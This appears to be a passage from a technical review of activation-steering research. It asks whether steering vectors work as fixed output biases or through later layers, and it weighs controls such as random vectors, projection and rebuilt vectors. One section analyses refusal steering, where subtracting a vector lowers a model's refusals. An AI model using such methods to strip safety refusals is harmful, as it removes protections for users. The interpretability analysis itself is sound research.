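The accuracies are better evidence that the variation matters. Training at the last layer could in principle have produced any constant vector, including the average change that the layer-14 vector causes there. If that average were enough to reach 40%, a last-layer vector could also have reached about 40%, but the trained one reached 29.4%. In Llama, the difference is even larger relative to the total gain, with 14.7% at the last layer and 24.7% at layer 9. The part of the effect that varies with context therefore probably contributes to the better scores.

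Two things weaken this argument. Training may have found a poor solution at the last layer, and a full logit bias might have done better than a vector because it has many more trainable parameters. A more direct test would add to the last layer the average change that the layer-14 vector causes there, then measure the accuracy. Sinii and colleagues do not appear to have tried this.

An early vector does not simply turn into the vector that training finds for a later layer. The change it makes quickly becomes almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for the layers it passes through. Normalisation can also limit a vector's effect. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, far below most of their neighbours. A vector trained for the position just after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 did not have this weakness, so that normalisation was the cause.

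### Removing the vector after a few layers

Steering could also start a process that continues without the vector. If the vector put the model into a "translate into Spanish" state, later layers could work from that state alone.

Shih and colleagues tested this by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it again at a later layer. The subtraction leaves only what the layers in between added to the residual stream in response. They used function vectors, which are built from the outputs of attention heads that help a model follow examples in its prompt. The tests covered two models and four word tasks.

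Subtracting the vector early removed the task-specific effect. The effect survived only when the vector was subtracted late in the network, at depths where comparison vectors of the same length had also begun to change the answer. The experiment therefore provided no evidence that the vector quickly sets up a self-sustaining task state. But early subtraction prevents the vector both from reaching the unembedding and from being read by a long series of layers, so the experiment can't show which of these the effect requires.

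Another test kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels. The steering effect did not reverse with the labels, and part of it stayed attached to the old word, as it would with a token bias.

In their state-tracking experiments, by contrast, an edit did change later computation. When they altered the internal value of a written state, a Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model trained on the task computed the next state from the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Random edits of the same kind had this effect in about 2% of cases. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly.

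In one version of the task, the altered value travelled mainly through a single attention connection in layer 22, which linked the written state to the position that predicts the next state. Cutting this connection removed 94% of the effect. In the other version, the route was spread out, and no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect. Both versions meet the same standard for changed computation, so meeting it does not require a concentrated route.

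A function vector added to the same kind of model also produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases. This doesn't establish that it made the same edit, because only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the state. Later layers may have converted the rest, or the vector may have promoted the answer in some other way.

### Refusal steering through the middle layers

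In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) give the most detailed account of how a middle-layer vector works through the network. They studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Their main vector is a model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones. Adding it at every position makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less.

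Cheng and colleagues treat the layers above the vector as a network of connections. Each connection runs from the output of one attention head or MLP to the input of a later one, or to the final logits. They measure a connection's importance by how much it contributes to the logit difference between the steered model's top token and the unsteered model's top token. Testing up to 195,865 connections one by one would take too long, so they estimate the contributions from gradients. They use fixed responses and only the positions where the two models have different top tokens.

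Next, they kept only the most important connections and set all the others to their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logit difference. The remaining connections alone recovered almost nothing.

The same connections also worked for other refusal vectors. In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two more vectors with different objectives. The three vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but their sets of important connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A set found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%.

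A small set of connections could still amount to a simple push toward refusal words, so it matters where the connections lead. These are the destinations of the most important connections for the main vector:

| Destination | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 50% | 52.8% | 56% |
| Attention values | 16% | 31.9% | 24% |
| Attention queries and keys | 0% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
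| Final logits | 34% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

Most of the connections in the table lead to components that process the signal further. But the table counts connections without weighting them by importance. The vector's direct path to the logits counts as one connection however much it contributes, so the table doesn't show how strong that path is.

### Freezing attention and removing the vector from its inputs

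Cheng and colleagues then blocked one route at a time while the models wrote freely. To freeze the attention patterns, they ran the unsteered model at each step on the text written so far and recorded how much each position attended to every other. They made the steered model use those weights when choosing the next token. They froze the attention values in the same way.

They also tested the vector's direct effect on the values by subtracting it, suitably normalised, only from the inputs to the value calculation. Changes made by earlier heads and MLPs could still affect the values. In the last test, they removed the vector from the MLP inputs in a similar way.

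They scored each run by the share of responses that complied with the request. Steering alone changed this share by about 89 percentage points, averaged over the three models and both directions of steering. The table lists how many points each intervention took away, averaged over the two directions:

| Intervention | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention patterns | 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 8.83 |
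| Freeze attention values | 65.5 | 78 | 48.5 | 64 |
| Remove the vector's direct effect on values | 47.5 | 62 | 31.5 | 47 |
| Remove the vector's direct effect on MLPs | 26 | 63 | 46.5 | 45.17 |

Steering barely depended on changing where the models attended, but depended heavily on changing what the attention heads passed on (the values). Most of the change in the values came from the vector itself, since removing its direct effect on them weakened steering almost three quarters as much as freezing them completely.

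These results are strong evidence that refusal steering acts through more than the vector's direct path to the unembedding. Freezing the values leaves this path open but removes almost three quarters of the effect. A static bias computed by multiplying the vector by the unembedding would therefore be a poor substitute for steering here. A bias fitted to the steered model's outputs could still do much better.

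We can't read the losses as separate shares of the effect. The losses from freezing the patterns, freezing the values and removing the direct effect on the MLPs add up to 118 points, which is more than steering achieved. One reason is that the routes feed into one another, so freezing an attention head also removes a signal that the MLPs above it would receive. Another is that refusing is nearly all-or-nothing. Suppose a refusal needs a push of 4 logits, and attention and the MLPs each supply 3. Together they supply enough, but blocking either one leaves only 3 and prevents the refusal, so each appears to account for the whole effect.

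### A fixed bias inside the network

The importance of the values is easier to understand from what a head does with the vector. Sinii and colleagues had left normalisation out of their proof, and Cheng and colleagues include it. If every position carries the vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$, its direct contribution to what a head writes at position $t$ is

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_i \frac{A_{ti}}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_i+\alpha v)}\Big)\,W_O W_V(\gamma\odot v)$$

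Here $A_{ti}$ is the attention that position $t$ gives to position $i$, $h_i$ is the stream at position $i$ before steering, and RMS is the root mean square of a vector's entries. The part after the brackets, which Cheng and colleagues call the steering value vector, contains only the steering vector and the model's weights. Its direction is the same in every context, and the number in brackets sets its size.

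This number would be constant if the steered stream had the same RMS at every position, because the attention weights sum to 1. In practice, the attention pattern affects it slightly through the normalisation. If the stream's RMS at one position is ten times its RMS elsewhere, a head that attends only to that position delivers a tenth as much of the steering vector as a head that attends elsewhere.

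Each head therefore adds something much like a static bias, but to the residual stream instead of the logits. Multiplying the vectors they add by the unembedding gives words that fit refusal. One head in layer 16 of Gemma gives "prohibition" and "forbidding", and another in layer 23 gives "wouldn" and "don", the beginnings of "wouldn't" and "don't". Projecting one of Gemma's trained vectors directly gave only unrelated fragments such as "httphttps", and the refusal words appeared only after the heads had transformed it.

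We shouldn't read too much into these words, since Cheng and colleagues selected them from the top 20 for each head. The full lists also contain many unrelated tokens, such as "ciudad" and "jButton" in the same list as "never". One head worked against the others, and words about harm appeared in its list only when the researchers reversed the sign of its vector.

Refusal steering seems to need layers that process these fixed contributions further. Removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs caused a 45-point drop, and about half of the most important connections lead to MLPs, which can respond to the same addition differently in different contexts. If the contributions went straight to the unembedding instead, refusal steering would be close to a static logit bias.

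We can see why with a single artificial neuron. Suppose it outputs 0 for any input up to 1, and the input minus 1 above that. In a context where its input is 0.2, adding 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.2. In a context where its input is 2, the same addition raises the output from 1 to 2, so the change passed to later layers is five times as large. Across many such neurons, a fixed addition could produce quite different changes in different contexts, or the differences could average out.

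Cheng and colleagues did not examine the MLPs closely, so the refusal study doesn't show which of these happens. One could find out by recording how each MLP responds to the vector on many texts, and then replacing the response with its average. If the models still refused as before, a fixed bias inside the network would be enough. Otherwise, steering would depend on how the response varies.

Refusal is also an unusually easy behaviour for a simple bias to reproduce. Models tend to refuse with a small set of phrases, such as "I cannot", usually early in the response. When Cheng and colleagues trained their additional vectors, using only the first 64 tokens of each example response worked much better than using all 512. A bias on a few opening words might therefore reproduce much of the behaviour, even if the vector produces it through a long chain of computation in the network. Cheng and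 colleagues did not compare the two.

### Why attention patterns may matter more for ActAdd

The small role of attention patterns is partly a matter of arithmetic. If steering adds the same vector $u$ to the key $k_j$ at every position, the match between a query $q$ and each key becomes

$$q\cdot(k_j+u) = q\cdot k_j + q\cdot u$$

The extra term is the same for every position, so it cancels in the softmax. *DISCO* (2025) proves this for steering that acts on the keys directly. Steering the residual stream only approximates this case, because normalisation makes the added part vary somewhat across positions.

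Changing the queries is different, because a new query can match some keys better than others. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied steering that adds a vector only to the queries, which can change behaviour effectively but only by redirecting attention. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the effect largely disappeared when they removed the parts of the vector that matched the main differences between keys, even when those differences made up only 20% of the total variation.

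Redirected attention can therefore carry a steering effect, although the effect of the refusal vectors barely depended on it because they could also act through the values and the MLPs. A static logit bias would reproduce the effect of redirected attention poorly, because that effect depends on the text at the positions that gain or lose attention.

ActAdd lies between these cases. It changes values as well as queries and keys, but only at a few positions near the start, so the extra term in the keys doesn't cancel. With CAA, the term doesn't cancel between the prompt and the generated text. Cheng and colleagues steered every position, including the prompt, so the small loss they found when they froze the attention patterns may not hold for ActAdd or CAA.

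Their freezing procedure would work on GPT-2-XL with the wedding vector. With the attention patterns frozen, later positions would attend to the altered word exactly as much as they do without steering. If wedding words then became much rarer, ActAdd would depend on redirecting attention, and a fixed bias would be an unlikely explanation. If they remained as common, the heads could be passing on nearly the same wedding-related push each time. It would still be unclear whether the 30 or more layers above the vector turn that push into something that depends on the story.

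## Controls that replace the steering vector

Experimenters can also learn what a steering vector does by replacing it with another vector. If the replacement works equally well, whatever the two vectors have in common is enough to explain the effect.

### Random directions

The usual replacement is a random vector of the same length, as in Turner and colleagues' test of the anger vector. If the steering vector works and random vectors don't, the steering vector's direction matters, not just its length.

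A vector that acts only as a logit bias would also pass a random-vector control easily. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt d$ with any fixed vector, or 0.014 if the residual stream has 5,120 entries. Random vectors are therefore nearly perpendicular to both the steering vector and the unembedding row of any given word, so a vector that points along the row for "contradiction" raises that word's logit far more than a random vector does.

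The steering vector that Yuan and Vlachos diagnosed as a label bias passed controls that replaced it with other vectors. Random vectors of the same length left the model's answers unchanged, as did vectors perpendicular to the original.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide an even clearer case in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They gave models a request and a list of 15 tools, such as a weather service and a calendar. Their steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations on requests for two of the tools. They added it once, just before the model wrote a tool's name. At the last layer, it switched the call to the intended tool for 56% to 78% of the 210 pairs, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs at any layer tested. But a vector added once at the last layer can only change the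 logits for the next token, and writing the first token of the intended name switched more pairs than steering did. Last-layer steering therefore far outperformed the random control while acting as a logit bias.

### SteerCheck

In the SteerCheck audit, Luo and colleagues used replacements that are harder to beat. They tested a CAA vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. On 128 questions, it raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the other answer by 4.23 on average. They compared it with 960 replacement vectors, all at equal KL strength:

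| Replacement | How they made it | Stronger than the original | Standard deviation of cosine with the original | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | random in every dimension | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA subspace | random mixture of the eight main directions of variation in the activations | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | CAA's own pair differences, each added or subtracted at random | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

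To pass the complete test, the vector had to beat all three families at the 1% significance level on two measures. On the first, the average effect, it beat the isotropic and PCA vectors but not the sign-randomised ones, because 4 of those 320 vectors had a stronger effect (p = 0.016). The second was the seventh-smallest effect among the 128 questions, which shows whether steering makes some answers worse. The vector failed this measure against every family, because it moved seven questions by at least 1.5 logits in the wrong direction and random vectors often did no worse. Luo and colleagues don't know how often this measure would detect a real effect, so they treat the failure as missing evidence rather than as evidence that the vector is unspecific.

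Luo and colleagues also constructed vectors with a chosen cosine to the direction that raises the score fastest. A cosine of 0.07 was enough to beat all 320 isotropic vectors, and the CAA vector had 0.15. A vector that slightly favoured the right answer word would also beat them. The CAA vector may contain a push toward "No", because in at least some of the data Luo and colleagues used to build vectors, the intended answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". Yuan and Vlachos's vector contained a similar push toward "contradiction". None of the three families tests for such a push.

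The isotropic vectors also raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the CAA vector's effect. Luo and colleagues don't explain this, but normalisation shrinks the original logits, which could contribute to the increase wherever the model initially favoured the sycophantic answer.

### How a vector from shuffled labels can still steer

Adding and subtracting pair differences at random often fails to remove what the labels put into the vector. Suppose all 128 pairs differ by exactly the same vector $d$, and chance gives 70 of them a plus and 58 a minus. The average is $12/128$ of $d$, which is short but still points along $d$. Scaling it up to match the strength of the original steering vector reproduces that vector. With 58 pluses and 70 minuses, the result would be its exact opposite.

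Real pairs also differ in ways they don't share, and Luo and colleagues work out how much this helps. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, $u$ the unit vector along the average difference, and $\epsilon_i$ a random sign. The replacement is

$$v_{\text{rand}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i d_i$$

Its component along $u$ has a typical size of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i\cdot u)/\sqrt n$, where rms is the root mean square over pairs, and its total length is about $\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)/\sqrt n$. The cosine with the original is the ratio of the two, so its standard deviation is approximately

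$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

$A$ is 1 if all pairs differ along a single line, and close to 0 if each differs mostly in its own direction. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more data doesn't make the randomised vectors less similar to the original. For the audited vector, $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58. Across 21 combinations of data, layer and model, using two related Qwen models, the standard deviation was never below 0.44, and its correlation with $A$ was 0.98.

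Four of the 320 randomised vectors beat the original, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. This result therefore doesn't mean that unrelated vectors steer as well as the original. Across all 960 replacements, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the original's effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.9 had 97%. Vectors pointing the opposite way lowered the score.

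The same reasoning explains the shuffle control in the label-bias audit, where a vector from randomised labels still flipped every answer. If activations differ mainly in whether the model is about to write "contradiction" or "entailment", a random split will usually put slightly more of one kind in one group. Yuan and Vlachos scaled every vector to a fixed length, so even this small imbalance produced a full-strength push. Another shuffle could just as easily have pushed toward "entailment", which would have changed nothing in a model that already gave that answer. A single shuffled vector is therefore a poor control, and experimenters should report results for many, along with their cosines to the original.

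This control is weakest for the vectors that work best. Braun and colleagues found that steering is more effective when the pair differences point in similar directions, which is when $A$ is high. We also can't tell from a high $A$ what the pairs have in common, which could be a concept or just an answer word.

### Vectors that passed the complete test

Luo and colleagues also checked whether any vector can pass their complete test. They tried vectors for one behaviour that should pass, switching from English to French, and a harder one, making text less toxic. They used 512 test items and 999 replacements per family, and balanced the random signs within each block of 16 pairs. The French vectors passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passes depend on the assumption that both signs are equally likely for every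 pair, and none of the vectors passed when the analysis allowed a slight departure from it.

The French result shows that the test can be passed, but it is not evidence against a static logit bias. French is an easy target for a bias over the whole vocabulary, which can raise "le", "de" and "est" and lower "the", "of" and "is".

Another experiment in the same paper is more useful for detecting an output push. It presented 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong about the fact and once with a user who was right. Both a vector that makes the model stick to the facts and a fixed push toward disagreement should help when the user is wrong, but only the fixed push should hurt when the user is right. Steering raised the correct answer's score for mistaken users in both models, under both scoring methods. It lowered that score for correct users in three of the four combinations of model and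 scoring method.

DeepSeek's results were different in free text. Human raters found that steering made it state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to mistaken users and 3 points more often to correct ones. A push toward disagreement should have made it do so less often to correct users. Qwen's answers hardly changed.

### Rebuilding a vector from the words it promotes

If a vector works only by promoting certain words, a new vector that promotes the same words should work too. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They gave it prompts with worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and summed the average outputs of the ten attention heads that contributed most to following the examples. Adding this function vector at layer 9 to prompts without examples raised average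 accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. (They counted only questions that the model could answer with examples.)

To see which words a function vector promotes, they passed it through the final normalisation and the unembedding. The vector for naming capitals gave " Moscow", " Bangkok" and " Paris". The one for opposites gave words such as "lesser" and "negate", and the one for translating into French gave meaningless fragments. They then searched for a new vector that gives the same probabilities to the top 100 tokens, and another that matches all 50,000 or so:

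| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital of a country | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The vectors rebuilt from 100 tokens matched their targets almost perfectly but had almost no effect on four tasks, so the top words don't explain what the original vectors do there. The rebuilt vectors did better on the capitals task, perhaps because a general push toward capital cities is enough if the model already associates France with Paris. In the opposites task, the answer could be almost any word, so no list of 100 would cover the possibilities.

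The last column is weak evidence that steering works by pushing the output toward certain tokens, even though promoting the right 50,000 tokens restores much of the effect. GPT-J's unembedding has far more rows than a vector has entries, so two vectors that give the same logits for every token must point in nearly the same direction. Matching the logits for all tokens therefore essentially recovers the original vector. The remaining losses may come from the vector's length, which the final normalisation discards, and from a less exact fit.

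Todd and colleagues also added the rebuilt vectors at layer 9, where later layers still process them, so the experiment does not compare function vectors with a logit bias. That comparison would require adding the token scores directly to the logits. Their results by layer are better evidence that function vectors do more than shift the logits directly. The vectors worked in early and middle layers, but their effect dropped sharply in late layers. A vector added late can still change the logits directly, so most of the effect must depend on later layers processing the vector.

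*AlgoTrace* (2025) also rebuilt vectors that trigger steps in a model's reasoning. The vector rebuilt from the top 100 tokens almost always had a smaller effect than the original, though the top tokens seemed to account for one vector's effect.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is a larger retest, covering up to 36 models. It tests whether function vectors work at all and does not appear to repeat the rebuilding. With the original settings, the vectors brought only 20% of the combinations of model and task to 90% of the accuracy that five examples give. An extensive search for better settings raised that share to 52%. In one Mistral model, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads. Todd and colleagues' result with ten heads in GPT-J may therefore not hold for many other models.

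The words that a vector promotes can also be a poor guide to what it does. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed vectors for 12 tasks and six models from the difference in activations between prompts with and without examples. On average, correct answers made up between 0.3% and 3.5% of the vectors' top 50 tokens, and they were nearly absent even for tasks where steering succeeded more than 90% of the time.

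Nadaf then applied the logit lens, which multiplies the steered residual stream at each layer by the unembedding. For naming an object's colour, the share of questions with the right answer among the top ten tokens rose from 1% to 92% in Mistral's chat model. In Llama and Gemma, the share stayed near zero for some tasks that steering solved, which Nadaf takes as a sign of a different mechanism. But at the last layer the lens shows the model's own prediction, so it can't miss an answer that the model is about to write. The readings may be low because Nadaf accepted a correct answer anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens covers only the next one.

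### Removing the output direction

Another control keeps the steering vector but removes the part that raises the answer's logit directly. If $w$ is the answer's unembedding row, the remaining vector is

$$v' = v - \frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Since $w\cdot v' = 0$, the direct path no longer pushes that token's logit up or down, apart from the rescaling by the final normalisation. The row $w$ has to include the learned constants of that normalisation. In Gemma 3 4B, the rows with and without these constants have a cosine similarity of only 0.81, so removing the row without them could leave a third of the direct push in place. To cover several tokens, experimenters remove the part of the steering vector that lies in the span of those tokens' rows. They can't do this for the whole vocabulary, because its rows span the entire residual stream and nothing of the vector would be left.

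Yuan and Vlachos recommend this projection but did not report a test of it. Wu and colleagues used it on their tool vectors at different depths. These are the shares of 30 pairs of tools for which steering still switched the call:

| Model and layer | Full vector | Without the intended tool's direction | Without all 15 tools' directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 21 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
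| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 25 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 31 | 93% | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 93% | 80% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 97% | 20% | 0% |

The steering vector depends entirely on the output directions at the last layer but works without them in the middle layers. When Wu and colleagues removed only the intended tool's direction, some switches survived at the last layer. These presumably came from lowering the logits of competing names, since they disappeared when Wu and colleagues removed those names' directions too.

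At the last layers, the vector kept at least 98.5% of its length on average after they removed the intended tool's direction, yet in Qwen it lost its whole effect. The length a vector loses is therefore a poor measure of how much its output push matters. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) relies on this measure for a vector that makes models use analogies. At high strength, this vector made the model repeat the word "Imagine" endlessly. Removing the unembedding directions of the problem tokens reduced the repetition by 75% to 92% and shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%. The paper takes this small change in length as confirmation that the vector is mostly semantic. But a vector that becomes 5% shorter has lost a component with 31% of its original length, and even a much smaller component can account for the entire effect. The better evidence for the paper's claim is that the shortened vector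 still produced analogies.

### Why a later layer can restore the push

The projection removes the output direction only at the layer where the experimenter adds the vector. Later layers can use what remains to add that direction back to the residual stream.

Suppose a wedding vector has 0.2 units along the unembedding row for " wedding" and 1 unit along a perpendicular direction that also represents weddings. A later attention head turns each unit of the perpendicular direction into 2 units along the row, so the full vector adds 2.2 units along the row in total. Projecting out the vector's original component along the row leaves 2 of those units, which reduces the effect by only 9%. If the vector is added at the last layer instead, no later head can convert the perpendicular part, and the projection removes the whole effect along the row.

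Sinii and colleagues found that vectors at most layers before the last produce similar average changes at the output. Nadaf's colour vector for Mistral caused later layers to produce answers that were almost absent from the vector itself.

A vector that keeps its effect after the projection therefore works through later layers, but that effect may still be a fixed bias. In the example, the head adds the same 2 units in every context. The tool experiment has the same limitation, because the model only has to name the intended tool regardless of the request, and a static bias on that name would produce the same result.

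Removing the output direction again after every later layer would not solve the problem, because steering could then never raise the answer's logit, even if it changed the model's reasoning in a way that led to that answer.

Wu and colleagues also replaced the steering vector with a vector of equal length along the output direction, which is the difference between the two names' unembedding rows. At layer 23 of Qwen, the steering vector switched 46% of pairs and the output direction switched none. Near the output, the output direction switched more pairs than the steering vector, with 78% against 67% at the last layer. Gemma and Llama showed the same reversal. Vectors of equal length are not equal doses, but the direct path can't easily explain a gap as large as the one at layer 23.

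Their most demanding test of the fixed-bias explanation applied vectors built with the old tool names to a list where every tool had a new name, such as "mail" for "send_email". A bias toward the old names can't produce the new ones. In the middle layers, the old vectors produced the intended new name for 44 of 210 pairs in Gemma, 27 in Llama and 13 in Qwen, compared with 1 to 4 for random vectors. Most of these switches still occurred after the output directions for all old and new names were removed. The vectors therefore contain some information about what a tool does. However, vectors rebuilt with the new names produced the intended name for 60 to 132 pairs, so much of the effect depended on the names.

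For ActAdd, the projection would test something different, because the wedding vector has no direct effect on newly generated words to remove. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the projection would instead remove part of what identifies a token as " wedding" in the input. If wedding words became rarer, the reason could be that later layers no longer detected the word.

Each of these controls tests a different explanation of a steering effect:

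| Control | Hypothesis it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors at equal length or KL | Any disturbance of this size has the effect | Whether the vector just promotes certain words |
| Random mixtures of the main activation directions | Any common variation in the activations has the effect | Whether the vector just promotes certain words |
| Sign-randomised pairs or shuffled labels | The effect doesn't depend on the labels | Whether the pairs share a concept or an answer word, and whether the replacements are too similar to the original |
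| Users who are right as well as wrong | The vector is a fixed push toward disagreement | Whether a bias on other words explains the effect |
| Vector rebuilt from its top tokens | The most strongly promoted words explain the effect | Whether a bias over the whole vocabulary would work |
| The answer's unembedding direction as the vector | A direct push on the answer explains the effect | Whether later layers add a constant push |
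| Projection against the unembedding | The effect needs the direct push | Whether later layers restore the same push in every context |
| Old vectors with new names | A bias toward the old names explains the effect | Whether a bias toward related words explains it |
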